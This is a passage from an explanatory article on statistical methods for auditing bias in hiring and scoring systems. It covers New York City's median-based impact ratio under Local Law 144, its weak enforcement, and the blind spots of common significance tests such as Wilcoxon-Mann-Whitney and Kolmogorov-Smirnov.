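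When scores vary continuously, though, the impact ratio is 1 whenever the groups have the same median. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 20, the full-sample median is 50, each group's scoring rate is 50%, and the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer could publish that figure and then interview only people scoring at least 70.

Under the rules, the auditor compares actual selection rates for tools that select people or sort them into classes, so the result reflects the cut-off in use. The auditor uses the median when a tool only produces a score. An auditor may also combine data from several employers using the same tool. The median then describes the combined sample and may be far from any one employer's cut-off.

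The worked example in the final rule also shows that an impact ratio can be based on very few people. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men in the example score above the median. Their scoring rate of 75% ties for the highest among the combined categories of sex and race, so their impact ratio is 1.00. If one more of the four had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the 168 people in the example.

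These calculations are a minimum, and an auditor may add others. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law requires no specific action in response to the results and that the department has set no requirement for statistical significance. An employer therefore must publish the ratios but does not have to prove that the tool is fair, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

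### Enforcement in 2026

The median measure remains part of the city's rules. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official rule page, lists the rule as adopted. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* directs complaints about missing audits, summaries or notices to the department, which has been able to enforce the law since July 5, 2023.

Enforcement was weak in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them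 never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

The city has since taken a tougher line on enforcement in general. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspections should produce more audits that follow the rule, but an audit can comply fully and still examine only one cut-off.

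### A critique of both legal measures

While the rules were still in draft, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither the ratio of averages nor the median measure could reliably detect bias. All four authors worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits of AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in what the law required. Their theoretical examples are simple enough for anyone to check.

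In one example, both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50, and their standard deviations start at 10 and move apart. Both legal measures equal 1 however much the standard deviations differ. With standard deviations of 2 and 18, a cut-off of 60 selects 29% of the more varied group and practically nobody from the less varied one. A cut-off of 40 selects 71% of the more varied group and practically everyone in the less varied one.

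In another example, group A's scores cluster around 50, while half of group B scores around 20 and the other half around 80. The means and medians are again equal, so both legal measures are 1. If every cluster has a standard deviation of 10, a cut-off of 70 selects 2% of group A and 42% of group B, and a cut-off of 30 selects 98% of group A and 58% of group B.

In both examples each group does better at some cut-offs, but the median can also miss a difference that favours only one group. In a further example from Filippi and colleagues, both groups' scores have two peaks. The lower halves are alike, centred on 30, while group A's upper half is centred on 70 and group B's on 80. If the upper halves have a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 75 selects 8% of group A and 42% of group B. No cut-off gives group A a meaningful advantage, yet the median measure is about 0.99 and the ratio of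 averages is 0.91.

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that use every cut-off. They set the cut-off to reject 1% of all candidates, then 2%, and so on, and calculate each group's impact ratio at each cut-off. One measure is the average of these ratios, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They suggest 0.8 as a passing mark for both but note that other thresholds are possible.

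Both measures would flag the system with standard deviations of 10 and 20. If the groups are the same size, group A's average impact ratio is about 0.76, and its ratio reaches 0.8 at about 63% of cut-offs. An average of 0.76 looks close to passing, but at a cut-off of 70, which selects the top 9% of all candidates, group A's ratio is 0.14. Group B passes on both measures, with an average ratio of about 0.94 and a ratio above 0.8 at every cut-off.

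Averaging across cut-offs can also hide the complete exclusion of a group at some of them. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical score distributions except for their top tenths, which score between 90 and 95 in group A and between 95 and 100 in group B. An employer who interviews the top 5% of all candidates interviews nobody from group A. But the groups have equal selection rates at every cut-off up to 90, so group A passes both tests comfortably, with an average impact ratio of about 0.93 and a ratio of at least 0.8 at about 91% of cut-offs.

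The cause is that the measures weight every cut-off equally, including those no employer would use. Filippi and colleagues allow for other weights and note that a good choice can greatly improve the measures, but they use equal weights throughout their analysis. They also recommend that auditors who know the actual cut-off test it directly.

### What happened with real recruitment scores

Filippi and colleagues then examined data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed everyone who scored at least 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose gender and ethnicity were known. For each of the 20 combinations of model and characteristic (gender or ethnicity), the researchers compared the impact ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off.

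They expected little difference, since the two cut-offs coincide when scores are symmetric around 50. But in 4 of the 20 settings, a group fell below 0.8 under one cut-off but not the other. The table shows which group it was in each case.

| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Impact ratio at the median | Impact ratio at 50 | Average over cut-offs | Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
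|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

Model 1 is a weak example, because its two ratios fall just on either side of 0.8. For model 2, the ratio was below 0.8 at the median but not at the company's cut-off. The strongest evidence comes from models 3 and 5, where the ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities met the 0.8 threshold at the median but not at the cut-off that decided their applications. Filippi and colleagues give these ratios without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much chance contributed, especially if the group was small.

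The ratio of averages was above 0.8 for every group in all four settings, including Black candidates under model 3, whose impact ratio was 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the cut-off of 50. DCWP's change from averages to the median was therefore an improvement on these data. The average over cut-offs also met the 0.8 threshold for candidates of two or more ethnicities in models 3 and 5, even though the company was selecting them at less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

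In most of the 20 settings, the median and the actual cut-off led to the same verdict. This is somewhat reassuring about this company, but its cut-off was in the middle of the scale. The results provide little evidence about employers who interview only a small fraction of applicants, where differences in spread matter most.

### Typical experience and rare harms

The median is a useful summary because it reflects the typical experience in a group and is little affected by extreme values, as Wang (2026) explains in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*. If five people wait 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20 minutes and a clerk mistakenly records the last wait as 2,000 minutes, the average jumps from 14 to 410 while the median stays at 13. Fixing the cut-off at the median also helps a regulator, because an auditor then cannot search for a more flattering one.

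The median's resistance to extreme values also makes it a poor guide to rare, serious harm. The median doesn't depend on how far above it the upper half of the values lie, so almost half of a group could fare much worse without changing it. Wang gives the example of a service where two groups have similar median waiting times, but a routing failure leaves a small fraction of people, mostly from one group, waiting for hours.

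Suppose everyone waits 10 minutes except 6% of group A, who wait five hours. Both medians are 10 minutes, but the average is 10 minutes in group B and about 27 in group A, so here the average shows the difference. Wang also suggests comparing a high percentile, such as the 90th or 95th. The 95th percentile is 10 minutes in group B and 300 in group A, but the 90th is 10 minutes in both, because fewer than a tenth of group A have a long wait. An auditor who reports only one high percentile may therefore miss the difference.

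Some analysts remove extreme values before comparing groups. Wang warns that these values often belong to the people with the worst outcomes, so removing them can hide the harm the audit should find. Wang recommends removing only clear data errors, such as duplicates and impossible values, and showing how the results change when they are left in.

Which part of the score distribution matters most depends on the decision. If a school uses scores to split pupils into two classes of equal size, the cut-off is the median, so comparing group medians is the right check. If an employer interviews one applicant in twenty, only the top of each distribution affects who gets an interview. A lender that rejects only its riskiest applicants needs to compare the groups at the high-risk end.

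### What to plot

Instead of relying on a single summary statistic, an auditor can plot the cumulative distribution of scores in each group. Each curve shows the share of the group scoring at or below each value. The vertical distance between the curves at any value is the gap in selection rates for a cut-off just above it. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the curves cross at 50, and the gap reaches about 16 percentage points near scores of 36 and 64, in opposite directions.

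The horizontal distance between the curves is the difference between the groups at a given percentile. In the same example, the 10th percentile is 37.2 in group A and 24.4 in group B, and the 90th percentile is 62.8 in group A and 75.6 in group B. If the groups had the same distribution, a plot of these differences (B minus A) across percentiles would be flat at zero. Here it rises from well below zero to well above it, crossing zero at the median. Of these plots, this one is best for waiting times and other outcomes where the size of the harm matters, because it shows the difference in minutes or points.

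For hiring, the most direct plot shows the impact ratio at each cut-off against the share of candidates rejected, as Filippi and colleagues do. The city's median measure is the point on this plot where half the candidates are rejected. Marking the cut-offs that employers use makes it easy to see whether the ratio is low there. A second plot, of the ratio of rejection rates, would show the disadvantage to group B at low cut-offs, which selection rates make look small.

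These plots are least certain at the extremes, where few people remain. Suppose an auditor has 100 people from each group and the sample rates match the true ones. At a cut-off of 50, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of group A's selection rate to group B's runs from 0.76 to 1.32. At a cut-off of 70, with about two people selected from group A, it runs from 0.04 to 0.56. The auditor should draw such intervals around the curve. Because each interval covers only its own cut-off, a claim about all cut-offs needs wider bounds.

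## Which differences each common test can detect

A plot can show an auditor where two score distributions differ, but not whether chance could explain the difference. A significance test addresses chance by first reducing all the scores to a single number, such as the gap between two shares. With enough data, the test can detect any difference between the groups that changes this number, but no others. The stated null hypothesis is often a poor guide to what a test can detect. Several common tests have the null hypothesis that the groups have the same distribution, yet respond to only some of the ways distributions can differ.

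### Mood's median test

Mood's median test has the null hypothesis that the groups have equal medians. The auditor finds the median of everyone's scores, calculates the share of each group that scores above it, and tests whether the two shares differ. New York City's impact ratio for hiring tools compares the same shares, so the test has the same weakness. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 20, half of each group scores above the median. With groups of equal size, the test rejects in about 6% of large audits, and adding more people does not raise that figure.

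### The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test

The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test compares each member of one group with each member of the other. If group A's scores are 40, 55 and 60 and group B's are 50, 58 and 70, there are nine pairs, and the member of group B has the higher score in six of them. Ties count as half. Software usually works out this count from people's ranks in the combined sample, which is why statisticians call the procedure a rank test. As the samples grow, the share of pairs in which group B scores higher approaches the probability of superiority,

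$$P(X < Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y),$$

where $X$ is the score of a random member of group A and $Y$ the score of a random member of group B.

Two groups with the same distribution have a probability of superiority of one half, but so do many pairs of groups with different distributions. Suppose both distributions are symmetric around 50. Reflecting every score around 50, so that 60 becomes 40, leaves each distribution unchanged but reverses which score in each pair is higher. Group B's score must therefore be higher exactly as often as it is lower, however different the two spreads are.

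Textbooks and software usually give the null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test as equal distributions. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that this is too broad and that the test concerns whether the probability of superiority is one half. Grendár (2026), in *Detection Coherence of Tests*, simulated two groups for which this probability was one half but the distributions differed. Both were normal with the same mean, and one variance was 100 times the other. With equal group sizes, the rejection rate levelled off near 0.095 as the sample grew. In another simulation, where the spreads were equal and the means differed by half a standard deviation, power rose to practically 100% at a sample size of about 200.

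The rate is 9.5% rather than 5% because the test's formula for sampling variation is correct only when the distributions are the same. With $n$ people in each group, the formula gives the share of pairs won a variance of about $1/(6n)$. If group B's scores are far more spread out than group A's, almost every member of group B scores above nearly all of group A or below nearly all of it. The share then behaves like the result of $n$ coin tosses, with a variance of $1/(4n)$. Its standard deviation is 1.22 times the formula's value, so the test gives a significant result in about 11% of audits instead of 5%. Grendár reports this as the upper limit for normal distributions and groups of equal size.

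With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 6%. Even with a million people in each group, an auditor would find no significant difference about 94% of the time, although a cut-off of 70 selects group B at seven times the rate of group A. The rejection rate also depends on group sizes, and is about 12.5% when the more varied group makes up a tenth of the sample but only about 0.7% when it makes up nine tenths. A system that gives a small minority much less varied scores than everyone else would therefore pass this test almost every time.

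Grendár traces the discovery of this problem to the mathematician Boris Gnedenko, who in 1958 constructed two different distributions that the test fails to distinguish. In a simpler example that Zaremba gave later, everyone in one group gets the same score, while half of the other group scores above it and half below. With equal group sizes, the test rejects in about 14% of audits, however large the audits are.

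Fairness researchers have used the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic to train models as well as to test them. In *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning For Fair Regression*, Zhao and Chen (2020) aim to make a model's numerical predictions, such as crime rates, independent of a protected characteristic. They criticise earlier methods for removing only correlation, which can leave other kinds of dependence. Their own method requires the share of pairs won by one group to be between one half and slightly above it. They take a share of one half to mean that the characteristic has no influence on the outcome, but a model could meet the requirement exactly while giving one group's predictions twice the spread of the other's. This is a practical concern because training adjusts the model until the share is close enough to one half, and the requirement does not make it equalise anything else.

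### Why rank tests are not tests of medians

Researchers often describe the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians. *Randomized approaches for identifiability analysis and model reduction in fibrin polymerization kinetics*, a paper on blood clotting, says it tests whether two samples come from distributions with the same median, but gives the null hypothesis as $P(X<Y)=\tfrac12$. Either hypothesis can be true when the other is false.

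Suppose half of each group scores evenly between 40 and 50. The other half scores evenly between 50 and 60 in group A and between 50 and 100 in group B. Both medians are 50, but a random member of group B outscores a random member of group A 60% of the time. With 500 people per group, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test would almost certainly reject. Mood's median test would reject in fewer than 10% of audits at any sample size.

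The medians can also differ when the probability of superiority is one half. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In group B, 40% of people have scores spread evenly from 20 to 35, and 60% have scores spread evenly from 60 to 70. Someone in group B who scores 65 outscores 65% of group A, so the probability of superiority is group B's average score divided by 100. That average is 50, so the probability is one half. But the medians are 50 and about 62, and a cut-off of 60 selects 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Mood's test would detect the difference in medians in a large enough sample, while the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test would reject in only about 6% of audits.

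Interpreting the result as a comparison of medians is correct if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in location, so that adding a fixed number of points to every score in one group would make them identical. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* states this condition and notes that groups with different means or medians usually have different spreads as well. *Statistics decrypted* gives the same condition and calls the procedure a test of both location and shape. Differences in shape can make the result significant even when the medians are identical, but the test detects them only if they change the probability of superiority, so this description is too broad.

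The test can compare medians as long as the two distributions have the same shape on some scale that keeps everyone in the same order, which is a slightly looser condition than these descriptions suggest. *Analyzing lognormal data* warns against reading the test as a comparison of medians when the data are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Two lognormal distributions with different medians have different shapes even if their logarithms are equally spread out, which is a good reason not to report a shift in the original units. But taking logarithms does not change anyone's rank, and if the logarithms are equally spread out, the two distributions have the same shape on the logarithmic scale. The test is therefore a valid test of equal medians for them.

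### The Brunner-Munzel and Levene tests

The Brunner-Munzel test also uses the probability of superiority, but its null hypothesis is that this probability is one half. It estimates the sampling variation from the data without assuming that the groups have the same distribution. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, it therefore rejects in about 5% of large audits, whatever the group sizes. An auditor can report the estimated probability with a confidence interval, as *Analyzing lognormal data* suggests. But as a check of independence, the test misses the same differences as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test.

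Levene's test is designed to detect differences in spread. It measures how far each person's score is from the centre of their own group, then compares the average distances. Its null hypothesis is that the groups have equal variances. *How do my distributions differ* points out that the older F test has the same null hypothesis but assumes normal distributions. Levene's test is less sensitive to departures from normality. When two groups of 30 people have standard deviations of 10 and 20, it has about 90% power to detect the difference. But if a system lowers every score in one group by 20 points, Levene's test can't detect the change, because the distances from that group's centre stay the same.

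### More than two groups, or several scores for each person

The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test to three or more groups. Its stated null hypothesis is that all groups have the same distribution, but it checks whether their average ranks differ when everyone is ranked together. Grendár gives an example with three normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1, 4 and 9. Each group is symmetric around 0, and so is the combined population, so a random member of any group has an even chance of outscoring a random person from that population. The expected average ranks are therefore equal whatever the group sizes, and the test can't reliably detect that one group's scores are three times as spread out as another's.

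With three or more groups, whether a test that compares average ranks can detect a difference may depend on the group sizes. Suppose a system gives marks from 1 to 9. A third of group A gets each of the marks 2, 4 and 9, a third of group B gets each of 1, 6 and 8, and a third of group C gets each of 3, 5 and 7. A random member of group A then outscores a random member of group B five times in nine. Group B has the same advantage over group C, and group C over group A. If the groups are the same size, these advantages cancel out and the average ranks are equal. If group A makes up 80% of the sample, group C ranks higher on average than group B, because most comparisons are with group A. A large enough audit would then detect the difference, although the distribution of marks within each group is unchanged.

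In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict where phone users will go next, and compared the prediction errors for owners of low-, mid- and high-tier smartphones. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test instead of comparing averages because the errors were skewed and Levene's test indicated that their spread differed between tiers. They measured unfairness by the Kruskal-Wallis effect size. Training on equal numbers of users from each tier reduced this effect size by 34%, which they report as a 34% improvement in fairness.

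That figure shows that the tiers' average ranks moved closer together, but not whether their spreads did. This may be only a modest problem here, because prediction errors are distances and can't be negative, so a tier with more varied errors will often have larger errors overall, which a rank test can detect. But the test could miss a tier with both more near-perfect predictions and more very bad ones, if the two balanced out. Comparing a high percentile of the errors in each tier would help reveal such a difference.

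The Friedman test applies when each person or case has several scores. It ranks the scores within each case and compares the average ranks. The clinical fairness score mFARM uses it to compare a model's answers about the same patient under different descriptions of race and gender. The stated null hypothesis is that, for each case, every condition produces the same distribution. In Grendár's example, three conditions have the same centre for each person, and their expected average ranks are equal even though random variation is two or three times as large in some conditions as in others. So a model whose answers were steady for one group and erratic for another could pass the Friedman test.

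### Tests that respond to every difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the groups' selection rates at any cut-off. This gap is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the test can detect any kind of difference, given enough data.

The test still needs enough data. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the population distance is about 0.16. At the 5% level, the sample distance must exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.19 with 100 people per group and 0.086 with 500. So a sample of 100 per group that matched the population exactly would not give a significant result. Chance often makes the sample distance larger than the population distance, so the test would detect the difference in many audits of that size and miss it in many others. With 500 per group, the test would almost never miss the difference.

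The required distance is the same at every score, so the test is relatively weak in the tails. In the earlier example where the groups differ only in their top tenths, a cut-off of 95 selects 10% of group B and nobody from group A. That is a distance of 0.10, and the required distance falls to 0.10 only when each group has about 370 people. An auditor who chose the cut-off of 95 in advance and compared only the two selection rates with an exact test would have about 94% power with 100 people per group.

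The paper by Zanella and colleagues also shows how much the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends on sample size. It compares the movement patterns of people with different phone models and marks two models as similar when the p-value is above 0.05. One pair marked as similar has a distance of 0.072, while a distance of only 0.01 is significant in a comparison of neighbourhood deprivation between much larger groups.

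Gursoy and Kakadiaris chose a different test, Anderson-Darling, for their criterion for prediction errors, which they call error parity. The test adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative distributions and gives gaps in the tails more weight. They rejected the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because it is weak in the tails and few software packages offer a version for more than two groups. They rejected the Kruskal-Wallis test for comparing averages because it assumes distributions of the same shape. The Anderson-Darling test is a much better choice for error parity than a rank test because, like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, it can detect any difference with enough data.

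Gursoy and Kakadiaris's case study, on forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties, shows a difficulty with large samples. They compared mostly white counties with others. The Anderson-Darling test rejected equality for all five forecasting models, each with at least 44,000 predictions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe the models as unfair, but also say that the differences in the spread of errors are mostly small and may not matter in practice.

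Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how similar people are within groups and between them. The auditor chooses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures the similarity of two scores, and calculates

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2E\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the scores of two random members of group A, $Y$ and $Y'$ are those of two random members of group B, and $E$ stands for the average. If the distributions are the same, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, and the result is zero.

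The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If $k(x,y)=xy$, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the group averages, so the test misses every difference that leaves the averages equal. A kernel is called characteristic if the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls smoothly as two scores move apart, is characteristic, but the auditor must still choose how quickly similarity falls. If it falls very slowly, the test responds mainly to differences in averages and needs a lot of data to detect anything else. MMD can also compare several outputs at once.

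An auditor can also train a classifier to guess people's groups from their scores and test it on people outside the training data. If the groups have the same score distribution, no classifier can do better than chance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of a model's predictions, which measure how much each input contributed to each person's result. If a classifier can tell groups apart by their explanations, the model does not meet the thesis's definition of equal treatment.

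What such a test can detect depends on what the classifier can learn. A simple logistic regression on a single score can only learn that higher scores are more common in one of the groups. Its AUC then equals the probability of superiority, so the test misses the same differences as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test. If both groups' scores were centered on 50, with standard deviations of 10 in group A and 20 in group B, the AUC would be 0.50. A more flexible classifier could learn that scores far from 50 in either direction are more likely to come from group B, and reach an AUC of about 0.70. Holding people out to test the classifier also leaves less data to train it.

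| Test | Stated null hypothesis | What it responds to | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood's median | Equal medians | Share of each group above the combined median | Equal medians with different spreads |
| Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney | Same distribution | Probability of superiority | Symmetric distributions with the same centre and different spreads |
| Kruskal-Wallis | Same distribution in all groups | Average rank of each group | Three normal distributions with equal means and different variances |
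| Friedman | Same distribution under every condition for each case | Average rank within cases | Conditions that differ only in how erratic the scores are |
| Brunner-Munzel | Probability of superiority is one half | Probability of superiority | Symmetric distributions with the same centre and different spreads |
| Levene | Equal variances | Average distance from the group's centre | The same number of points added to every score in one group |
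| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Same distribution | Largest gap between cumulative distributions | None with enough data; in smaller samples, differences in the tails |
| Anderson-Darling | Same distribution | Gaps at all scores, with more weight in the tails | None with enough data; in smaller samples, any small difference |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Same distribution | Similarity within groups compared with similarity between them | None with enough data; in smaller samples, differences that suit the kernel badly |
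| Classifier-based | Same distribution | How well a classifier can guess people's groups | Any pattern the classifier can't learn |

### Permutation tests

Auditors can combine almost any of these measures with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a result chance alone produces. If the groups have the same distribution, the test keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level. Shuffling causes problems when the auditor wants to test something narrower, such as equal false negative rates, because it makes the groups alike in every respect, including those the auditor did not intend to test.

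In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio and colleagues simulate a classifier that misses 10% of positive cases in both groups. Each group has 200 people, of whom about 160 are positive in one group and 40 in the other. An ordinary permutation test at the 5% level wrongly reports unequal false negative rates in about 12% of audits. This happens because shuffling the group labels leaves about 100 positive cases in each group. The gap between two rates varies less with 100 cases in each group than with 160 and 40, so comparison with the shuffled data makes the observed gap look more unusual than it is.

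They fix this by dividing the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle. This correction, called studentizing, lowers the false alarm rate in the simulation to about 4.9%. The Brunner-Munzel test similarly corrects the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test by using a standard error that remains valid when the distributions differ.

The same paper finds that the permutation test in the audit tool FairTest can reject too often or too rarely. FairTest measures the correlation between a protected characteristic, such as age, and a model's errors. In the simulations, the errors average zero at every value of the characteristic but are much larger for people with low values, so they depend strongly on the characteristic but are uncorrelated with it. When the characteristic is spread evenly from almost 0 to 1, FairTest rejects in 75% of audits and the repaired test in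 4.3%. When most people have values near the minimum and a few have much higher ones, FairTest rejects in 0.99% of audits and the repaired test in 5.0%.

The low rate comes from the few people with very high values of the characteristic. They have the most influence on the correlation, but in the real data their errors are tiny, so the correlation stays close to zero. Shuffling gives some of them large errors, so the shuffled correlations vary more than the real ones. A model with seriously unequal errors is therefore less likely to fail the test than a model whose errors do not depend on the characteristic.

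The repair corrects the rejection rate, but DiCiccio and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired test has little power to detect dependence when the correlation is zero. They say that an auditor who wants to detect such dependence should choose a different measure. Whether FairTest's 75% rejection rate is an error also depends on what the auditor is testing for. It is badly wrong for a test of correlation, because the correlation is zero. But if the auditor is testing for dependence, each of those rejections is correct, and the repaired test misses the dependence in about 96% of audits.

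Gursoy and Kakadiaris also use permutation tests in their error parity procedure. After a significant Anderson-Darling result, they compare the groups' means, variances, skewness and kurtosis without studentizing. For one COVID-19 model, the standard deviation of the errors was 59% in mostly white counties and 112% in the others, and the mostly white counties supplied about three quarters of the predictions. Under these conditions, a test at the 1% level would report different means in about 6% of audits even if the means were equal. The observed gap of six percentage points is probably too large to be a false positive of this kind, given the number of predictions. Kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, was 940 in one group and 1,550 in the other for the same model, and the difference was not significant. Because kurtosis depends on a handful of extreme errors, even thousands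 of predictions may give the test little power to detect a difference.

### Power against different kinds of difference

No test can have good power against every small difference. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016), citing 1995 work by Janssen, reports that any goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a sample comes from a specified distribution, has poor power against small differences except in a limited number of "directions", or kinds of difference. Directions could include a shift of the whole distribution, a change in spread, or an extra peak. "Small" here means close to the limit of what a sample of a given size could reveal. Even a test that can detect every kind of difference given enough data has good power in only a few directions when the sample is limited.

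Tests that compare two groups face a similar trade-off. The table shows how often two tests reject the null hypothesis when each group has 100 people and scores are normally distributed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is almost the same in both rows.

| Difference between the groups | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney rejects | Levene rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 50 and 54, both standard deviations 10 | 0.16 | 78% | 5% |
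| Both means 50, standard deviations of 10 and 20 | 0.16 | 6% | over 99% |

An auditor who knows what kind of difference would cause harm can choose a test with good power against it. Running several tests covers more kinds of difference, but the auditor must then correct for multiple comparisons, which reduces the power of each test.

### Whether auditors should abandon rank tests

Grendár concludes that researchers should stop testing whether distributions are equal with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, Kruskal-Wallis and Friedman tests, or with the logrank test, which medical researchers use to compare survival times. Even with a very large sample, a non-significant result may mean either that the distributions are equal or that they differ in a way the test can't detect. A significant result can also mislead, because the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test still rejects at some fixed rate, such as 9.5%,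 when the probability of superiority is one half, meaning that neither group tends to score higher.

One defence of these tests is that they work when the distributions differ only by a shift. Grendár accepts this and gives a broader condition for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test. The test can detect any difference if, as scores rise, members of one group become steadily more common relative to the other. That group then has the higher selection rate at every cut-off where the rates differ, so its probability of superiority must be above one half. But he objects that auditors cannot confirm such a condition from the data. This objection is strong for a fairness audit, because the auditor is trying to find out, among other things, whether the distributions have the same shape.

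The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test has nearly the same problem when the probability of superiority is close to one half. This matters because a real system will almost never have a probability of exactly one half. If the standard deviations are 10 and 20 and the means are 50 and 50.5, the probability of superiority is about 0.509, and the test needs about 17,000 people per group for 80% power. Yet a cut-off of 70 would select 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. With 500 people per group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would almost certainly detect the difference between these distributions.

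Rank tests are much easier to justify when the auditor wants to know whether one group tends to outscore the other. This is a sensible question about a hiring or lending system, and the answer is easy to explain, for example that a random member of group B outscores a random member of group A 60% of the time. Grendár's 2025 paper supports this use. It keeps the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, takes a probability of one half as the null hypothesis, and derives the corresponding sampling variation. The Brunner-Munzel test also tests this null hypothesis. By the standards of Grendár's 2026 paper, such a test has no blind spot, because its null hypothesis matches what it measures. But even with this null hypothesis it is not a test of independence, because it can't detect a difference in spread between groups with the same centre.

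Grendár's advice is therefore right for an audit of independence, but too sweeping if it discourages tests of superiority. To check independence, an auditor should use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the Anderson-Darling test, or MMD with a characteristic kernel, and collect enough data to detect the differences that matter. To check whether one group tends to score higher, the Brunner-Munzel test with a confidence interval is better, and it usually needs fewer people than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect a simple shift. The auditor should choose between these questions before seeing the scores, because a vendor who chose afterwards could report whichever result was non-significant.

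## Whether fairness or unfairness should be the null hypothesis

A significance test rejects the null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong enough. In most fairness tests, the null hypothesis is that the groups do not differ, so having too little data favours the system's owner. An auditor can instead use the null hypothesis that the groups differ by at least some margin. Having too little data then leads the auditor to withhold approval.

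In the running example, with 50 of 100 applicants selected from group A and 44 of 100 from group B, the test of equal selection rates gave a p-value of 0.40. Suppose the employer and the auditor had agreed on a margin of 10 percentage points. A test of the hypothesis that group A's rate is at least 10 points higher gives a p-value of about 0.29. The auditor can't reject either hypothesis, so the employer can truthfully say that the audit found no significant evidence of a gap, and a critic can truthfully say the same about evidence against a gap of at least 10 points.

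| | Null hypothesis: fair | Null hypothesis: unfair |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assumes at the start | The selection rates are equal | The selection rates differ by at least 10 points |
| Effect of thin data | The owner usually avoids an adverse finding | The owner usually fails to get approval |
| Mistake limited to 5% | Reporting a gap when there is none | Approving a system with a gap of 10 points or more |
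| Mistake with no limit | Missing a real gap | Withholding approval from a system with no gap |
| Sentence allowed after a rejection | "The system selects the groups at different rates." | "Any gap is smaller than 10 points." |
| Sentence allowed otherwise | "The audit did not establish a gap." | "The audit did not establish that the gap is below 10 points." |

An auditor who takes unfairness as the null hypothesis must set a margin above zero, the largest gap that still counts as fair, because no sample can rule out every tiny gap. They also need a fairly large sample. With 100 people per group and selection rates near 45%, population gaps of up to about 12 points would remain plausible even if the sample rates were identical. With a ten-point margin, no system could pass until the audit covered about 135 people per group.

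### Two methods that issue certificates

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses both null hypotheses, fairness for flagging a group and unfairness for certifying one. Its method examines many groups at once, such as every combination of race, sex and age. A group's disparity is the average of some measure within the group, such as the false positive rate, minus a target, such as the average for everyone. The auditor flags a group by rejecting the hypothesis that its disparity is within a tolerance, and certifies a group by rejecting the hypothesis that its disparity is outside the tolerance. A group with too little data usually gets neither a flag nor a certificate.

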